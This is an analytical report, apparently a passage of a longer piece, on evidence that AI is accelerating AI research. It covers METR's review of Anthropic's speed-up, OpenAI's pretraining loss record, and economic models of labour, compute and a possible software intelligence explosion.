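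METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) presents later data on how AI affects software developers. This time, programmers from the first trial took about 18% less time with AI, and new recruits about 4% less, though neither result was precise enough to exclude a small slowdown. METR thought both figures probably understated the benefit, because the trial was losing the people and tasks that AI helped most. Some programmers would not take part if they might have to work without AI, and others held back the tasks on which they most wanted its help.

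This problem will get worse as AI improves. A fair test needs a comparison group that works without AI, and few people at an AI company would now agree to join one. METR's assessment instead compares Anthropic with its own past, which requires separating AI's contribution from everything else that changed.

### OpenAI's pretraining record

OpenAI has released a different kind of evidence. On 22 November its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published the pretraining loss of its models. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. At each point in the text, the model gives a probability to every possible next token, and the loss depends on the probability p that it gave to the token that actually came next:

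loss = average of −ln(p)

Better predictions give a lower loss. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of 50% would have a loss of 0.69. The loss values below come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), and the right-hand column converts them into the probability that a typical correct token received, assuming that OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual:

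| Model | Loss | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| The model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | about 0.76 | 47% |
| Where OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | about 0.68–0.70 | 50% |

OpenAI measured the loss of all its models on the same sample of its own code, which it had kept out of their training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a METR analysis by Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), fits two straight lines to the results. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. At the recent rate, loss would fall from 0.76 to 0.69 in five to six months, compared with more than three years at the old rate.

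This is surprising because the usual scaling laws predict a slowdown. They describe loss as a fixed minimum plus a part that shrinks as compute grows. Each doubling of compute shrinks that part by the same fraction, so it lowers loss by less than the doubling before. For loss to fall faster, compute must grow much more quickly than before or the methods must improve.

The forum user gw (2026) offers a simpler explanation in *gw's Shortform*. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Around March 2026 it produced a model known as Spud, which its president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw suggests that OpenAI fixed its problems, applied a backlog of ordinary human ideas, and then used computing power it had not been able to exploit. gw does not insist that this is what happened, but thinks METR should have treated it as the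 default explanation.

The loss values support gw to some extent. The slow line falls only about 0.07 in the roughly three years before February 2026, less than the 0.08 drop from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. OpenAI's pretraining had evidently been improving unusually slowly, so that period is a bad baseline. Between GPT-4's release in March 2023 and autumn 2026, loss fell from 0.91 to about 0.76, or roughly 0.04 a year on average. If OpenAI was only catching up, the rate should drop back towards that average in 2027, and a rate still near 0.156 would make that explanation hard to defend.

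Loss is also a poor measure of capability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had almost the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, which happens after pretraining. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, makes the same point about his company and publishes its loss curve.

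OpenAI's loss broke from its trend in 2026, but broader capability indexes did not. To explain the gap, METR hypothesised on 5 December that models may differ in how well they use a long series of output tokens, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). A model could then get better at predicting the next token without improving as much at reasoning through a problem that takes thousands of tokens.

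The loss record is good evidence that pretraining sped up in 2026, but it adds little to the case that AI was the cause, because it doesn't show who or what produced the improvement. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining, like the recent one in mathematics, could conceivably come as soon as 2027, which suggests he doesn't believe it has happened yet.

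### Whether Anthropic has crossed its own threshold

Anthropic's safety policy defines a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress", which METR calls an early warning threshold. As Cotra describes the version in force since July 2026, it has two conditions:

- Anthropic observes or expects that overall capabilities are improving twice as fast as they did at the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research.
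- The change is plausibly due to AI automating research, and not to faster growth in compute or other inputs.

In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster but that it did not yet believe the speed had doubled, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). The private version, which METR read, was less definite. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate of the speedup was just below a factor of 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but called it plausible that "we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two". It concluded that the public report had understated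 the acceleration overall.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the models of 15 July was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed the threshold. After reading METR's assessment and the policy, Cotra thinks Anthropic has crossed it. Anthropic says in its share prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

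The policy's wording could support either view. METR compared recent progress with an average over the nineteen months to October 2025, whereas the policy refers to the fastest sustained rate. If Anthropic's index had at some point sustained a rise of 18 points a year, the threshold would be 36 points a year, well above the recent 29. The policy also covers overall capabilities, while METR measured well-specified tasks. But Anthropic only has to expect a doubling, not observe one, and AI only has to be a plausible cause. If Anthropic thinks it may meet the threshold imminently, it is already close to expecting a doubling.

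Public evidence makes it plausible that Anthropic has crossed the threshold, but an estimate of 1.9 with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8 can't settle whether it has. In practice, research that goes 1.97 times as fast is no different from research that goes twice as fast. The episode is more informative about how companies report such numbers. Anthropic's private and public reports drew on much the same evidence, but the public one left out the uncertainty suggesting that the pace could be faster.

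### Whether Anthropic has reason to exaggerate

Anthropic published its data on code and staff output within days of filing to go public, months before the prospectus appeared. Tom's Hardware pointed out that nobody had audited the figures. METR's assessment came out in the same month as the planned share sale, which the Associated Press thought could be the biggest ever. Investors will pay more for a company whose product helps build its next product. Anthropic also invited METR in, chose what to show it and had the right to redact what it wrote.

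METR takes no payment from the companies it evaluates, although Anthropic gave it free tokens for the work. It depends on Anthropic's goodwill for future access, which might make it reluctant to embarrass the company. But it published a finding that what Anthropic reported publicly was misleadingly low, which a friendly evaluator could have left out.

The August report also doesn't look like an attempt to exaggerate. To impress investors, Anthropic could have published its private estimate of nearly 2, along with its admission that the true figure might be higher, but it chose a more modest description. It also removed most of the evidence METR found persuasive, which would have done little to promote the company. Anthropic's stated reason for the removal, that rivals could use the information, is a more convincing explanation than promotion.

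Anthropic also has reasons to understate the pace. Faster self-improvement worries regulators and the public, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was calling on the industry to slow down while METR's staff were still at work. Commercial interest could have biased the published figures in either direction. The code counts and staff estimates are the most vulnerable to such bias because no outsider has checked them. METR's figure of 1.9 is less vulnerable, though it still comes from scores that Anthropic supplied. Mowshowitz wants Congress to see the unredacted assessment and supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal to subpoena the company for what it knows.

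## Whether a shortage of computing power for experiments limits the speed-up

AI has made code easier to write, but testing an idea still takes chips. One Anthropic researcher reported being "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute, no longer bottlenecked on code", according to Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of a dispute over how much of Anthropic's recent progress came from extra chips. METR expects no shortage of compute at Anthropic over the next year, but the company is buying chips very quickly. The forecast therefore leaves open how much faster research could go if AI supplied far more labour and the number of chips stayed the same.

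### How labour and compute combine

Economists have a standard formula for two inputs that can partly replace each other, the constant-elasticity production function. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* applies it to AI research:

F = (γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

K is the compute available for experiments, L is research labour (human or AI), and γ is the weight on compute. F is the resulting research effort, which drives software progress.

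The elasticity of substitution, σ, is the percentage by which a cost-minimising company increases its compute per researcher when researchers become 1% more expensive relative to compute. When σ is above 1, labour and compute are substitutes, and plenty of one can make up for a lack of the other. When σ is below 1, they are complements, and the scarcer input limits research output. When σ equals 1, the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ), the same form that METR used to combine code with the rest of a researcher's work.

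Suppose the two inputs have equal weight and the amount of compute never changes. Research effort then grows as follows:

| Increase in labour | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 1.5 times | 1.7 times | 1.9 times |
| 10 times | 1.8 times | 3.2 times | 4.3 times |
| 100 times | 2.0 times | 10 times | 30 times |

For example, for a tenfold increase in labour at σ = 0.5, ρ is −1 and the formula gives 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5/10), or about 1.8. Even infinite labour would only double research effort at that elasticity. If compute also rose tenfold, research effort would rise tenfold whatever the elasticity.

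The values in the columns are similar in the top row but differ widely in the bottom one. A company whose AI triples its researchers' output would therefore get much the same speed-up whether or not it would later reach a serious bottleneck. Smooth progress so far is weak evidence that a hundredfold increase in labour would also speed up research substantially.

The ceiling also depends heavily on how far σ is below 1. At σ = 0.8, a tenfold rise in labour multiplies research effort by 2.7, and no increase in labour can multiply it by more than 16. Labour and compute would still be complements, but a laboratory could speed up a great deal before the shortage of chips prevented further gains.

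### What AI companies' spending suggests

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu looked at how four companies divided their budgets between people and chips. Their data cover DeepMind from 2014, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and the Chinese company DeepSeek from 2023, all up to 2024. This gives 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Each observation required the number of staff, average pay, the price of renting chips and the amount of research compute. Companies rarely publish these numbers, so Whitfill and Wu pieced them together from financial statements, job advertisements, salary websites and estimates of the compute behind known models.

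The method follows from the definition of σ. If the price of compute halves relative to researchers' pay, a company with σ = 0.5 uses 1.4 times as much compute per researcher, while one with σ = 2.58 uses six times as much.

Whitfill and Wu used two versions of the model to estimate σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute. In the raw-compute version, research can use any computation, and the estimate was σ = 2.58, which makes labour and compute strong substitutes. In the frontier-experiments version, research needs experiments close to the size of the company's largest training runs, and the estimate was σ = −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra labour achieves nothing without more experiments.

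The versions produce different results because experiments became cheaper in one and more expensive in the other. Computation became much cheaper over the decade compared with researchers, and companies devoted a growing share of their spending to it, which is what companies do when the two are substitutes. But the largest models grew faster than computation became cheaper. If the price of a computation halves while the largest training run grows tenfold, an experiment of that size costs five times as much. Measured this way, companies spent a growing share of their money on experiments that were becoming more expensive, as they would if their researchers couldn't do without them.

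Whitfill and Wu repeated the estimates with different data and assumptions:

| Data used | σ, raw compute | σ, frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |

Calculating compute prices a different way brings the raw-compute estimate below 1, where the inputs become complements. The paper describes its results as qualitatively similar throughout, but this is true of the right-hand column and not of the raw-compute estimates.

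The frontier-experiments estimate has a more basic problem, which is that Whitfill and Wu had no record of each company's research compute. They assumed that it was always one third of training compute, a ratio The Information had reported for OpenAI in 2024. The number of frontier-sized experiments a company could run therefore never changes in their data, and the estimate rests almost entirely on changes in headcount. They acknowledge that it could be badly wrong for this reason. The ratio is also doubtful, since Epoch AI estimated that final training runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's research and development compute that year, although the two sources may separate training from research differently. An incorrect ratio would not matter if the true one had stayed constant, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did.

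One statistical argument supports the frontier-experiments version. The estimate of σ fell from 2.58 to about zero when the size of training runs was taken into account, and it should not have changed if raw compute were the right measure. But that comparison uses the same doubtful data. The study shows that the answer depends on whether research needs large experiments, but it can't show whether research does need them. It also measures what happened when companies hired more people. An AI system that thinks faster or better than the existing staff might make up for missing chips in ways that new recruits could not.

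### An experiment that could decide between them

Whitfill and Wu want to run randomised trials to measure σ directly, and *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* makes a broader case for settling such disagreements by testing. METR's pilot on speeding up a fine-tuning script could be a starting point, though a trial to measure σ would also have to vary the compute.

The experiment would need four sets of teams working on the same research problem. One would get ordinary amounts of labour and compute, the second ten times the labour, the third ten times the compute, and the fourth ten times both. AI agents could supply the extra labour. If labour and compute are complements, multiplying the gain from more labour alone by the gain from more compute alone will give a smaller number than the gain from raising both. With equal weights, the product would be about 3.3 at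 σ = 0.5, 10 at σ = 1 and 19 at σ = 2, compared with a gain of 10 for the teams with more of both.

To choose between raw compute and frontier experiments, the organisers would also have to test every team's improvements on a much larger model. If the teams with extra labour found many improvements on small models, but few of those worked on the large one, that would support the frontier-experiments version. If the improvements carried over, small experiments would be enough and raw compute would be the better measure. The large test runs would be expensive, so an AI company is the most likely place for such a trial. A company could start cheaply by randomly varying its own teams' compute quotas.

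### Getting more research from the same chips

Even if labour can't replace experiments, it may reduce the compute they need. If a laboratory used to need models trained with a hundredth of the frontier's compute to get results it could trust, and now needs only a thousandth, it can test ten times as many ideas on the same chips. Whitfill and Wu include this possibility in their model, but point out that a fixed ability to extrapolate from small experiments does not affect whether research can take off. The ability has to improve, so AI systems would need to become better than today's researchers at predicting what will work in a large model.

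Small experiments may only partly replace large ones. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reports evidence that much of the measured gain in efficiency may come from a handful of changes that help more as training runs get larger. Small experiments will tend to understate or miss the value of such changes. The article also suggests that most software progress might come from better data. If so, the main question is how well small models can reveal which data are good, and they may be better or worse at this than at revealing which model designs are good.

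A laboratory can also choose its experiments better. Raising the success rate from one experiment in five to two in five would increase the number of successes as much as doubling the chips. However, this requires judging which ideas are promising, which AI systems have so far been worst at. Running experiments without errors requires less judgement. If bugs ruin a fifth of a laboratory's experiments, agents that catch every bug before launch would increase the number of useful results by 25%, but the laboratory can make that gain only once.

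More efficient code is the most convincing answer to the bottleneck objection, because AI systems are already good at producing it. If an experiment runs twice as fast, the same chips can run two in the time one used to take. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that better algorithms have historically made both experiments and training runs more efficient, so research that uses compute also reduces how much each experiment needs. However, the gains in real systems can be much smaller than in benchmarks. Whitfill and Wu mention AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind agent whose discoveries shortened language model training by 1%.

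If research needs frontier-sized experiments, more efficient algorithms allow more of them only if the company doesn't use the whole gain to train more capable models. Suppose a new algorithm halves the compute needed for a given result. A company that responds by training a model that would previously have needed twice as much compute still needs just as many chips for each experiment near the frontier. It could instead hold the capability of its largest models steady for a while and run twice as many experiments. That would be hard while rivals were releasing better models, but it might be worth it if the experiments soon led to much faster progress.

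These replies make a hard ceiling less likely, but they don't show that labour can grow indefinitely on a fixed stock of chips. In a July 2026 note for METR, Whitfill and Tom Cunningham listed experiments among the things that might make an acceleration fade, but did not find the evidence for any of them overwhelming.

### Working back from a doubled pace

Another way to study the relationship between labour and compute is to look at the speed-up at Anthropic. METR estimates that the company's rate of progress has roughly doubled, and Cotra asks how much faster its researchers must be working if AI is responsible for the increase.

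Faster researchers don't make training compute grow any faster, so software has to provide all of the acceleration. If software normally accounts for two thirds of progress, doubling the total requires software to advance 2.5 times as fast:

(2/3 × 2.5) + 1/3 = 2

If software normally accounts for half, it has to advance three times as fast. Cotra gives a range of 2.5 to 3 but widens it to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's part in it are uncertain.

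Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute matter equally and that σ is 1, so software progress rises with the square root of labour. Making software progress two to three times as fast then takes four to nine times the labour.

The last step allows for diminishing returns. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, while the number of human researchers grows at roughly its old rate, so AI has to help more and more to sustain the new pace. Cotra thinks that after several months of this, the uplift needed today may be about 10 times. Anthropic's staff have informally reported a similar uplift of 12 times, though people are poor judges of how much AI speeds them up.

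Cotra means a speed-up, as if researchers had ten days for every day that passed for everyone else, and doubts that Anthropic could have achieved that speed-up by hiring any number of people.

The calculation is sensitive to the importance of labour relative to compute. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research proposes this formula for the speed of software progress:

software progress = (labour uplift)^0.55 × (experiment compute)^0.45

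The exponents are guesses. Greenblatt also finds 0.7 and 0.3 somewhat plausible, in either order, and trusts the formula only for increases of less than about 30 times. He assumes that two thirds of AI progress comes from software, so a fourfold labour uplift makes software progress about 2.15 times as fast and overall progress about 1.75 times as fast. The table applies the same method to other exponents, with experiment compute held fixed:

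| Exponent on labour | Exponent on compute | Labour uplift needed to double overall progress |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 3.7 times |
| 0.55 | 0.45 | 5.3 times |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 6.3 times |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 21 times |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 39 times |

Anthropic's view in April 2026 seems to have been close to the bottom row. It estimated that doubling the overall pace of progress would take roughly ten times the uplift it was then observing. If it meant ten times the fourfold gain in its staff survey, the required uplift would be 40-fold. Greenblatt is very sceptical of this estimate, because by his formula a 40-fold uplift would make progress more than five times as fast. As he understands the AI Futures Project's model, doubling the pace would take an uplift of about eightfold.

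Cotra's starting point also matters. If AI alone has made Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast, as METR's main estimates imply, Greenblatt's formula gives a labour uplift of about 3.7 times before accounting for diminishing returns. With the lower figure of 1.3, it gives about 2. Thomas Kwa of METR put the uplift from coding agents at around 2.5 in July. A labour uplift of 10 times is therefore possible, but near the high end of what the public evidence supports.

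### How much of the acceleration compute explains

Cotra's calculation assumes that Anthropic's experiment compute grew no faster than it otherwise would have. Karthik Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, thinks this is unlikely because Anthropic had a strong incentive to give researchers more chips once AI made them more productive.

Tadepalli uses Greenblatt's exponents, 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for compute. If AI makes researchers four times as productive, and compute is available at a constant price, the company does best to quadruple its research compute too. The additional labour multiplies the pace of software progress by 4^0.55, or 2.14, and the additional compute multiplies it by 4^0.45, or 1.87, which together make progress four times as fast. Measured by the exponents, AI accounts for 55% of the speed-up and compute for 45%.

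Tadepalli divides the 80% of the acceleration that METR attributed to AI in the same proportions, so AI accounts for 44% of the whole, compute accounts for 36%, and 20% remains unexplained. If experiment compute has grown 2.5 times as much as it would have without AI, a labour uplift of 2.5, instead of 5.3, is enough to make software progress 2.5 times as fast and so double overall progress.

The result depends on assuming that each additional unit of compute costs the same as the one before. According to Barlark, Tadepalli concedes that this is probably false. A company has to buy the chips or take them away from training and customers, and either can become more expensive as it needs more chips. AI's share reaches 80%, with compute supplying the rest, only if the cost of extra compute rises about 2.5-fold with every doubling.

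A smaller rise in cost already changes the picture considerably. The next table assumes Greenblatt's exponents, a fourfold labour uplift, and a company that adds research compute until another chip is no longer worth its cost:

| Rise in cost with each doubling of compute | Increase in research compute | AI's share of the credit | Compute's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 times | 55% | 45% |
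| 1.5 times | 2.0 times | 72% | 28% |
| 2 times | 1.6 times | 78% | 22% |
| 2.5 times | 1.5 times | 81% | 19% |

The table splits only the joint contribution of AI and compute. If σ is below 1, compute's share is larger, because productive researchers are then even more valuable when they have chips. Barlark reports that in this case AI's share stays below 75% even if the cost rises fourfold with each doubling.

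Anthropic paid a premium for short-term chips and would have lost sales by taking chips from customers, which suggests that extra compute was expensive. Both facts support the lower rows of the table.

Spending figures also give Tadepalli's argument only limited support. In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You traces the company's spending from $433 million in 2023 to a rate of nearly $40 billion a year in the third quarter of 2026. Epoch AI estimates that it spent about $6.8 billion in 2025, so the latest figure is only somewhat above the trend. Anthropic's compute was already growing rapidly before progress sped up, so continued growth at the same rate can't explain the acceleration. For compute to explain 36% of it, research would probably need a larger share of the chips than before. That share was around 60% in 2025 and plausibly anywhere from 27% to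 64% in the first half of 2026, so a large increase is unlikely.

Tadepalli has a good answer to the further objection that Anthropic may have been slow to move its chips. For AI to get 80% of the credit, the company would have to have made less than a third of the best adjustment after a year. Tadepalli would be shocked by this, since dividing up compute is among the most important decisions a leading laboratory makes.

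Part of the disagreement is about how much of the effect to credit to AI. Suppose Anthropic bought more research chips only because AI had made its researchers more productive. METR could reasonably credit AI with the whole effect, because the company wouldn't have wanted the chips without AI, even though AI would have achieved less without the chips. Tadepalli suggests that METR may have counted this way. If so, 80% and 44% could both be right, but only the lower number would measure what AI can do without additional compute.

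Better data could resolve the rest. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a measure of how the company allocates its compute. A monthly series going back to early 2025, rather than a single snapshot, would show whether research compute rose faster once AI began to help.

### What the dispute means for chips on order

Kwa considers a case in which compute grows eightfold in two years. Suppose that labour grows a hundredfold over the same period because AI does most of the research, and that the two inputs again have equal weight:

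| Elasticity | Research effort with the old chips | Research effort with eight times the chips | Gain from the new chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.5 | 2 times | 15 times | 7.5 times |
| σ = 1 | 10 times | 28 times | 2.8 times |
| σ = 2 | 30 times | 41 times | 1.4 times |

If σ is 0.5, late chip deliveries would slow research almost in proportion to the shortfall in chips, and a laboratory that had automated its research would get only a brief burst of progress between deliveries. If σ is 2, most of the speed-up would come without the new chips, so orders for them would be little help in predicting when it might start.

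New chips will probably matter a good deal in the next year or two, even if compute is not a severe bottleneck. Using Greenblatt's exponents, Kwa calculates that tripling compute every year raises research effort about 1.6-fold a year without any contribution from AI. If researchers became 3.5 times as productive over two years while compute grew eightfold, research effort would rise about fivefold, compared with only a doubling from the productivity gain alone.

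The same reasoning applies to attempts to slow AI down. The AI Futures Project has proposed capping the compute that companies use for research and training, and Tadepalli's argument makes such caps look more effective. They would work best if σ is low. If σ is well above 1, a company could respond to a cap on experiments by running more AI researchers on its remaining chips, unless the cap also covered the compute used to run them.

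## Whether the acceleration can sustain itself

The fifth premise of the committed-compute argument is that the speed-up will sustain itself, or will at least be large. There are good reasons to expect a large speed-up if AI takes over the research. The evidence is much more evenly balanced on whether progress would then keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips. Even if it did not, a growing supply of chips could keep progress fast.

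### Why ideas get harder to find

Researchers can make each discovery only once, and they tend to make the easy ones early. Tadepalli gives two examples of easy gains that AI researchers have already used up: removing duplicated text from training data, and correcting the balance between a model's size and the amount of data it learns from. Economists have found the same pattern in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, where steady progress takes more and more research.

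AI research is unusual because its results can supply more researchers. If better software halves the compute that an AI researcher needs, the same chips can run twice as many. Forethought gives a simple example of how rising difficulty can outweigh this gain. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double its efficiency, so after two months the chips can run two researchers. Suppose each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last. The two researchers then need three months to write the next six papers, and four researchers need four and a half months to write the 18 after that. Each doubling takes longer than the one before, so progress keeps slowing.

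Now suppose each doubling takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last. The second doubling takes a month and a half, the third takes slightly over a month, and in theory the researchers become infinitely efficient after eight months. Progress speeds up if each doubling takes less than twice as many papers as the last, and slows down if it takes more.

### The growth equation

Economists describe the same contest with an equation:

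growth rate of software = a × R^λ × S^(−β)

S is the level of software, R is the research input, and a is a constant. As before, λ falls below 1 when researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, for example, quadrupling S halves the software growth rate that the same research input produces.

The returns to software research, r, equal λ/β. This is the number of times software doubles for each doubling of cumulative research input. If AI does all the research, and research input rises in proportion to S, the equation becomes:

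growth rate of software = a × S^(λ−β)

Growth then accelerates only if λ is larger than β, which means r is above 1. If r is exactly 1, software grows exponentially at a constant rate, and if r is lower, growth slows.

That version assumes that labour is the only input, but researchers also need chips for experiments. Suppose research input depends on labour L and experiment compute C:

R = L^α × C^(1−α)

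If the elasticity of substitution is 1, as in the case from the previous section, and compute is fixed while AI labour rises in proportion to S, research input rises only as S^α. The growth rate is then proportional to S^(αλ−β), so acceleration now requires αλ > β, or equivalently αr > 1. With Greenblatt's α of 0.55, r would have to be above about 1.8.

When r is 1.2 and α is 0.55, growth would accelerate if research needed no experiments. Because it does need them, the relevant figure is αr, which is 0.66, and the acceleration fades. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, each doubling takes about 12% longer than the one before. A laboratory whose first doubling took one month would need almost three months for its tenth. It would still complete nearly eight doublings in the first year, so a fading acceleration can be very large.

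The outcome changes if compute keeps growing. Software grows steadily when the growth in research input exactly offsets the growing difficulty of finding ideas, which happens when:

growth of software = r × (α × growth of labour + (1−α) × growth of compute)

If AI labour grows as fast as software, solving this equation gives a steady rate for software of r(1−α)/(1−αr) times the growth of compute. In this example that is 0.54/0.34, or about 1.6 times. The table assumes that compute grows 3.3-fold a year, as Epoch AI estimates for the world's AI chips, and that human staff grow 2.3-fold a year, the rate Tadepalli reports for OpenAI:

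| Who does the research | What happens to compute | Long-run software doublings per year |
|---|---|---|
| People | Experiment compute grows | 1.7 |
| AI | All compute is fixed | Falls towards zero |
| AI | Experiment compute grows, but not the compute that runs AI researchers | 2.7 |
| AI | Both grow | 6.1 |

The last figure is higher because new chips also run more AI researchers. It is probably too high, since a laboratory would have to coordinate ever more agents.

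Software progress in the bottom two rows is much faster than with human researchers, but it settles at a steady rate instead of continuing to accelerate. It would fade if chip deliveries stopped, though an outsider who saw it rise from 1.7 to 2.7 doublings a year might think a self-sustaining acceleration had begun.

### Estimates of the returns to research

The same reasoning allows researchers to estimate r from history. If software has grown steadily, r is its growth rate divided by the growth rate of research input. Forethought and Tadepalli report these estimates, most of which use the number of researchers as the input:

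| Field | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Computer vision, earlier estimate | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
| Computer vision, later estimate | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Running language models (Tadepalli's own estimate) | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Most of these central estimates are above 1, but only the range for language models excludes values below 1. Forethought also gives central estimates of 1.1 for linear programming and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles called satisfiability problems. It is doubtful how much we can learn about language models from such fields.

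Forethought argues that the true value of r for AI is higher, because most of the data measure only how efficiently developers can train a model. New capabilities and improvements made after training might each raise r by up to a factor of two, which brings Forethought's best guess to between 1 and 4. It lowers this guess to between 0.5 and 2 for a world with fixed hardware, because past researchers had more compute for experiments each year.

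Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, estimate r at 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. They define r differently, as αλ/β, so their figure already allows for fixed experiment compute. With an α of 0.55, it would correspond to an r of about 2.2 in the growth equation above, so they are more optimistic than the worked example despite using the same number.

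Allowing for experiments may not be enough to correct the historical estimates. Forethought suggests that growing hardware may have let researchers find new easy gains at each scale. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of algorithms and T is training compute. In this example, better algorithms help only until A reaches T, after which only more compute can raise capability. However, researchers may have found so many algorithms that work best at large scale because they expected to have more chips each year. With a fixed number of chips, they would have had more reason to look for other kinds.

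### How large an explosion might be

Forethought calculated what would happen if AI took over the research and the first doubling of software took a month. With an r of 0.7, each doubling would take 35% longer than the last, and software would still improve about 30-fold in just under a year. With an r of 3, each doubling would take 37% less time than the last. The formula would reach infinity in less than three months, so physical limits would have to end the acceleration.

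Davidson and Houlden ran a more detailed simulation of the same situation. It begins when a company can replace every researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast. The chips never increase, and the simulation draws three uncertain quantities at random:

- The initial speed-up of software progress is between 2 and 32 times, with a median of 8.
- The value of r, on their definition, is between 0.4 and 3.6.
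- Software can improve by between 6 and 16 factors of ten before it reaches its limits. As it improves, r falls steadily to zero.

Davidson and Houlden conclude there is roughly a 60% chance of getting more than three years of AI progress in less than one year, and a 20% chance of getting more than ten. A year of progress means what AI has recently gained in a year from chips and software together. They call their model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and have little confidence in the exact numbers.

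The initial speed-up accounts for much of the 60%. Davidson and Houlden assume that software provides half of recent progress, so making software progress eight times as fast would bring four years of overall progress in one year, even if the pace never rose again. A much larger explosion would need a high r and distant limits. The median r of 1.2 would not sustain a long acceleration. If software can improve by ten orders of magnitude before reaching its limit, r falls from 1.2 to below 1 after five or six doublings, when software is about 45 times as good as at the start.

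The simulation is therefore better evidence that the speed-up would be large than that it would sustain itself. It also assumes that the company never pauses for people to understand the results, check that new systems are safe or assess legal risks.

### Research tasks that only people can do

AI systems can't yet do all the research. Tadepalli models research as a set of tasks, some of which AI can do and some of which only people can. The tasks complement one another, so people hold back the whole process however cheap AI labour becomes. With unlimited AI labour and an unchanged human staff, research output can rise by at most this factor:

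(1 − share of tasks AI can do)^(−1/(1−σ))

Here σ measures how easily one research task can replace another. The table compares tasks that cannot replace each other at all with Tadepalli's main assumption, a σ of 0.61:

| Share of tasks AI can do | Largest increase if σ = 0 | Largest increase if σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 6 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 370 times |
| 95% | 20 times | 2,200 times |
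| 99% | 100 times | 130,000 times |

A laboratory could therefore speed up enormously while people still did a small part of the work. But the acceleration can continue only if the human share keeps shrinking fast enough. Tadepalli calls this "capability progress", meaning AI learns to do more kinds of tasks.

AI must also become more efficient, so that it can do the same tasks with less compute. If AI learned to plan experiments in addition to writing code, a laboratory with a fixed number of chips would have to move some of them from coding to planning. Greater efficiency is the only way to run more AI researchers on the same hardware. A software intelligence explosion requires AI to become both more capable and more efficient, and extra progress in one can't make up for a lack of progress in the other.

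Tadepalli estimates that the compute needed for a given task falls by a factor of about 2.5 each year, while research staff grow by a factor of about 2.4. These rates give efficiency research a return of 1.07, barely above the threshold of 1.

Tadepalli bases the estimate for capability on METR's time horizons. Tadepalli calculates from the lengths of METR's tasks that each doubling of the horizon lets AI automate about 60% of the work that only people could do before. If people still did half the research, one doubling would reduce their share to about 20%, and another to 8%. After removing the part of horizon growth that came from more compute, Tadepalli gets a return of 3.45, well above the threshold.

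Tadepalli then varied all the inputs at random within the published ranges. Both conditions held in 49% of the trials. Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion, because the ranges only represent the existing evidence. Efficiency had the lower return in 80% of the trials, and its rate of progress was by far the largest source of uncertainty. No explosion occurred in the fifth of trials where efficiency progressed slowest, but one occurred in 85% of the fifth where it progressed fastest.

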